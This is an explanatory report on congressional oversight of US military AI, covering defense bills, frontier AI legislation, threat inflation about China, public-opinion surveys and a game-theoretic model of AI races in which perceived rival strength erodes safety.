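The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. The Senate never debated its own, because a vote to bring it to the floor failed 50 to 46, according to the government watchdog POGO (2026). In mid-September the two chambers were about to negotiate a joint text. In late October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) still urged them to include strong safeguards. No final text appears to be public, so the human controls, targeting records and incident repository remain proposals.

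Even if they survive, Congress will have to make sure the Pentagon carries them out. The previous year's act told the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models, but the first assessments are not due until January 2028 and are mandatory only for systems with at least 500 users a year. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems might have only a few users. The same act also required a committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026, but three months later no public information showed whether it existed.

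Another section of that act addresses the delay claim without granting an exemption. When the Pentagon writes security rules for AI contractors, it must weigh the drawbacks of slowing development against the benefit of reducing risks. Hegseth, by contrast, had already decided in his January memo that slowness was the greater danger.

### The frontier AI bills

Congress is also considering three bills on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal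 safety standards.

The bills target the companies that build models, not the agencies that use them. Hashim and colleagues do not discuss military or intelligence uses, so their comparison cannot rule out an exclusion or waiver for such uses in any of the three. Whether a bill covers models built for those uses would depend largely on how it defines release or deployment. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test a model even before internal use, so the testing could cover a model that a company later sells to the Pentagon. A law that applies only to public release might miss a model built for a single classified customer.

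None of the bills has passed, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start until 18 months after it passed. The competition argument would apply most directly to the MONITOR Act, because if approval delayed a release, the military would have to wait like everyone else or ask for an exemption.

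## Why such claims persuade, and what pushes them towards error

Members of Congress who vote on rules for military AI learn much of what they know about the Chinese army from the agencies those rules would bind. Even if the agencies are entirely honest, they have several reasons to overstate a rival's strength, and a few habits that can lead them to miss what it can do.

Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear*, define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create more concern about a threat than "a disinterested analysis would justify". Some of the scholars they discuss think officials do this deliberately, while others think officials frighten themselves first.

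### Why officials overstate

Fear of blame is the simplest reason such claims tend towards error. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, writes that politicians can suffer far more for appearing to underestimate a threat than for overestimating it. An analyst who expects ten times as much blame for missing a Chinese weapon as for warning of one that never appears will minimize expected blame by warning whenever the chance of the weapon is above one in eleven. Such a low threshold can be sensible for a warning, but a legislator who hears the warning without the odds may think the weapon is probable.

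The evidence that fear of blame leads people to overestimate threats is mostly anecdotal, and there are exceptions. In 2012 Barack Obama mocked Mitt Romney for calling Russia America's biggest geopolitical threat, and Rosenberg notes that overestimating the threat hurt Romney. The Pentagon's forecasts of Soviet missiles in the 1960s were too low, although fear of blame should have pushed them up.

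Military planners have to prepare for unlikely events, so their documents are full of worst cases. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* describes how leaders exaggerate without lying, by mentioning a dangerous possibility and leaving out its probability. It compares this to warning beginners on a gentle slope in New Hampshire about avalanches, with true stories of skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies. A statement that China "could" field a certain drone swarm by 2028 also leaves out the probability, so nobody can weigh the threat against the harm from dropping a test.

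Agencies and contractors also gain from alarm about foreign threats. A few organisations receive the benefits of a larger programme, while the costs are spread over taxpayers who have little reason to study missile estimates. The Cato Institute adds that these organisations keep promoting a threat after it has shrunk. Rivalry between them sometimes corrects exaggerated claims, since the air force may dispute an army claim that would take money from its own budget. That check is probably weaker for exemptions, because the air force loses no money when the army is exempted from an audit.

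People outside government have learned to use the same appeal. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. But a claim can still be true when the people making it have a motive to exaggerate. Western agencies stood to gain from alarm about the Soviet biological weapons programme, which was larger than they thought.

Critics could correct many of these errors if they could see the evidence. *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann, 2004) examined the case that President George W. Bush's administration made for invading Iraq. Shortly before Congress voted in October 2002, the administration released part of an intelligence estimate that supported its claims about Iraqi weapons, but kept 40 caveats and dissents secret. In one dissent, the State Department's intelligence bureau concluded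 that aluminium tubes central to the claim that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme were not meant for nuclear use. The government declassified the dissents in July 2003, after the invasion. Members of Congress could have read the full estimate in a secure room before the vote, but apparently few did.

### Telling inflation from honest error

Kaufmann gives four signs of threat inflation, any one of which is enough:

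- a claim goes beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible;
- officials assume the worst on several questions that have little to do with one another;
- they demand less proof for alarming evidence than for reassuring evidence;
- they argue in a circle, for example by citing a ruler's hostility as proof of his weapons and the weapons as proof of his hostility.

He finds all four in the Iraq case and blames senior officials, not the intelligence agencies. He also thinks most of the causes are permanent features of American politics, including the president's control of intelligence and the weakness of the press and the opposition on foreign policy. But he warns that a single case can't show how often such failures happen.

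Realists, who explain foreign policy mainly by the insecurity of states, are more forgiving. As Thrall and Cramer summarise their view, leaders cannot know a rival's intentions and have to plan for bad ones, so much apparent inflation is ordinary disagreement that looks dishonest only in hindsight. Krebs and Kaufmann (2005), in *Selling the Market Short?*, argued over the role of public debate before the war. Thrall and Cramer cite Krebs for the point that observers can seldom tell at the time which estimates are implausible. This is a serious problem for the first of Kaufmann's signs, but less of one for circular reasoning, which anyone can spot in an official's own words.

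Psychologists offer a third explanation, that people tend to attribute a rival's behaviour to its character and their own to circumstances. An American official could therefore sincerely see a Chinese drone contract as aggression and a similar Pentagon contract as a precaution. The Cato Institute suspects that scholars diagnose such mistakes too readily, partly because they find it flattering to correct them, and that leaders more often mislead on purpose.

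The right remedy depends on whether officials make honest mistakes or pick the evidence they like. Better intelligence would help only in the first case. Showing legislators the probabilities and the dissents along with the claim would help in both.

### Why estimates can also be too low

India surprised the United States in May 1998 by testing nuclear weapons. Indian engineers knew when American satellites passed overhead and hid their preparations, often by working at night. David Jeremiah, a retired admiral who reviewed the failure for the CIA, also blamed American officials' assumption that India's new government would act as they themselves would. The governing party's election manifesto had promised a nuclear option.

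Analysts can make the same mistake about technology. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been enriching uranium with large magnetic machines called calutrons. The United States had given up that method decades earlier, and Western analysts had not expected anyone to revive it. The surprise probably made officials readier to believe the worst about Iraq in 2002, which may have contributed to their overestimating its weapons programs.

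Chinese AI companies have also taken a different approach from American ones. Abiri cites a report that DeepSeek spent about $6 million to train a model comparable to one from OpenAI, while American competitors spent roughly $100 million, although DeepSeek's total development costs were probably much higher. An analyst who judged China's progress only by counting its advanced chips would have missed this. Chinese military units also have good reason to hide how well or badly their targeting software works.

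### Changing the question

A claim about a rival can persuade people who still favour oversight to support an exemption. Kaufmann borrows the explanation from voting theory. Suppose 60 of 100 legislators want to keep an audit and 40 want to drop it. The 40 will struggle to change the others' minds about audits. But if they turn the vote into a choice about beating China, and 20 of the 60 care more about that than about the audit, the exemption wins by 60 to 40 even though nobody has changed their mind about audits. The tactic works best on unfamiliar subjects, where few people have settled views, and on security questions, where opponents fear looking weak.

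Representative Ted Yoho recalled that he had run for Congress to get rid of foreign aid, but he backed a 2018 law that created an agency to finance development abroad. "It is all about China," he said, in remarks quoted by Rosenberg. The law expanded a programme and did not weaken oversight, but Yoho's change shows that foreign rivalry can lead a legislator to support what he once opposed.

### Survey experiments

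Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who later assessed NSPM-11, ran the best-known experiment on how rivals affect public support for military AI. *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) gave randomly chosen groups of Americans different information about autonomous weapons and compared their answers with those of people who received none. Support for developing the weapons rose significantly among people who read that foreign countries or armed groups were developing them. Horowitz said in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* that people's moral qualms suddenly "go away" when they hear this.

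That remark is stronger than Horowitz's data support. He used a convenience sample of people who were easy to recruit, not a cross-section of the country. Charli Carpenter, whose own 2013 survey had found that most Americans opposed such weapons, objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) that his scenarios all favoured the weapons. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that some respondents had read that the weapons were no more effective than others, but he conceded that he had not tested a scenario in which they were worse. He claimed only that opinion depends on context.

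GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports a much weaker effect in a 2018 survey that randomly assigned 2,000 American adults to read one of three short news articles or none. An article in which a national security official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China barely changed support for military AI. One in which Elon Musk warned that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%. However, everyone, including those who read no article, had first read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The official's article may have had little effect because people had already absorbed most of its message.

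The same survey shows that the public can easily misjudge a rival. Each respondent was asked about one country. Of those asked about China, 52% rated its AI research above average or best in the world, compared with 46% of those asked about America, which was ahead at the time.

Recent findings on public support for autonomous weapons are also mixed. *AI on the Battlefield?*, a 2025 study of 2,500 Americans, found that people who saw more competition from other countries were more likely to support using the weapons. This is a correlation, and people who like military power may notice rivals more. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a 2026 experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, which found no significant difference in support between scenarios with a terrorist group and those with an aggressive state as the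 enemy. The experiment did not vary how advanced the enemy's technology was.

Polls suggest that Americans want to lead in AI but would not give up safety to do so. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10. Yet *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, from Change Research, reports that in April 2026 most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to call being the AI leader important (54% to 34%, according to Pew Research Center, 2026).

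None of these surveys asked whether intelligence agencies should be exempt from audits. They are also weak evidence of how legislators would vote, because a respondent reads one message, answers within minutes and bears no consequences, while a senator hears from party leaders, lobbyists and generals over several months and can be blamed for the result. Elites may also hold different views to begin with. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to choose between packages of AI rules whose features varied at random. Both the public and elites favoured safety over innovation, but elites did so less strongly.

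### A model of a race

Persuasion matters because a belief about a rival can change how carefully a country builds its own systems. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out how in *Racing to the precipice* (2016), a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. With two teams, it works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1.
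2. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*. The higher score wins.
3. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to both teams.
4. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the loser. The number *e*, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

Suppose both teams know that the leader is ahead by a gap *g*. To overtake, the follower has to choose a safety level just below *s* − *g*, where *s* is the leader's. Winning is then worth about *s* − *g* to the follower, and losing is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. The follower therefore overtakes if *s* is greater than *g*/*e*, so the leader can afford a safety level of at most

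*s = g / e*

With an enmity of 0.6 and a gap of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If the gap shrinks to 0.06, the leader's safety falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. The follower also cuts its safety, from 0.2 to 0.04, to try to keep up. With a gap of 0.6 or more, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

The leader acts on its belief about the gap, which may be wrong. In the table, the true gap is always 0.3, and the follower knows this.

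| Gap the leader believes in | Leader's safety | Winner | Chance of disaster | Value to the leader |
|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0.06 (rival overestimated) | 0.1 | Leader | 90% | 0.10 |
| 0.30 (correct) | 0.5 | Leader | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.60 (rival underestimated) | 1.0 | Follower | About 30% | About 0.28 |

Overestimating the rival makes the leader take unnecessary risks, and underestimating the rival makes it lose the race. With these numbers the overestimate is worse, but the underestimate would be worse if enmity were close to 1, because the leader would then get almost nothing from a rival's safe victory.

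### When better information helps

Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that information can make a race more dangerous. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is again 0.6, the average chance of disaster is 17% when neither team knows any capability, even its own. It is 58% when each team knows only its own and 48% when both teams know both. Teams that don't know whether the race is close gain less, on average, from cutting safety slightly. But few real organisations know so little about their own capability, so the more relevant comparison is between 58% and 48%, in which openness reduces the danger.

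Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager extended this work in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). They found that learning about a rival can let teams relax if they turn out to be far apart, but makes them compete harder if they turn out to be close. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is likely to decide the winner.

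Accurate measurements of Chinese military AI would reduce the pressure to cut back on safety if they showed China was far behind, and increase it if they showed China was close. A false report that China is close creates the same pressure as a true one.

These models assume a single finish line and a disaster that hurts both sides equally. Military software has no obvious finish line, and a bad targeting tool mostly harms the people near the target. The models also assume that safety always reduces speed, which is not true of an audit after deployment. Abiri cites a model with different assumptions, by Keith Jin Deng Chan, Gleb Papyshev and Masaru Yarime, in which strict AI regulation becomes the best policy when foreign competition is strong.

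### Abiri's case and the best reply

Abiri supports his claim that leads do not last by pointing out that the top American model's advantage over the best Chinese one on Arena fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, despite America's much greater computing power. Arena is a poor guide to performance on hard tasks, but other measurements also put the American lead at only months.

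He also argues that good rules need not cause much delay. After Congress reformed drug approval in 1992 and later years, the median review time for a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. A British scheme that let financial firms test products under supervision cut authorisation time by 40%. He accepts that bad rules are costly, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

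The best reply is that most of this evidence supports the opposite conclusion. If a lead disappears within months, a country can stay ahead only by advancing continuously, so recurring delays like the one in the drone-swarm example are especially harmful. Abiri's examples also come from companies, which can earn customers' trust by passing a review, a benefit that doesn't apply to a unit defending a base against drones.

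Abiri considers a related argument, that democracies must build the most powerful AI first so that authoritarian states cannot use it to impose their values. He answers that rushing to get ahead gives rivals the technology, because models leak and others can remove their safeguards. This is convincing for models released to the public but less so for a classified system on an isolated network, although spies did get designs out of the Manhattan Project.

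The reply shows that a few months can matter, but not that a country has to give up oversight to save them. American drug reviews became faster because the regulator received more money and worked to deadlines, and companies still needed its approval. The Pentagon did the opposite when it cut the staff of its independent testing office.
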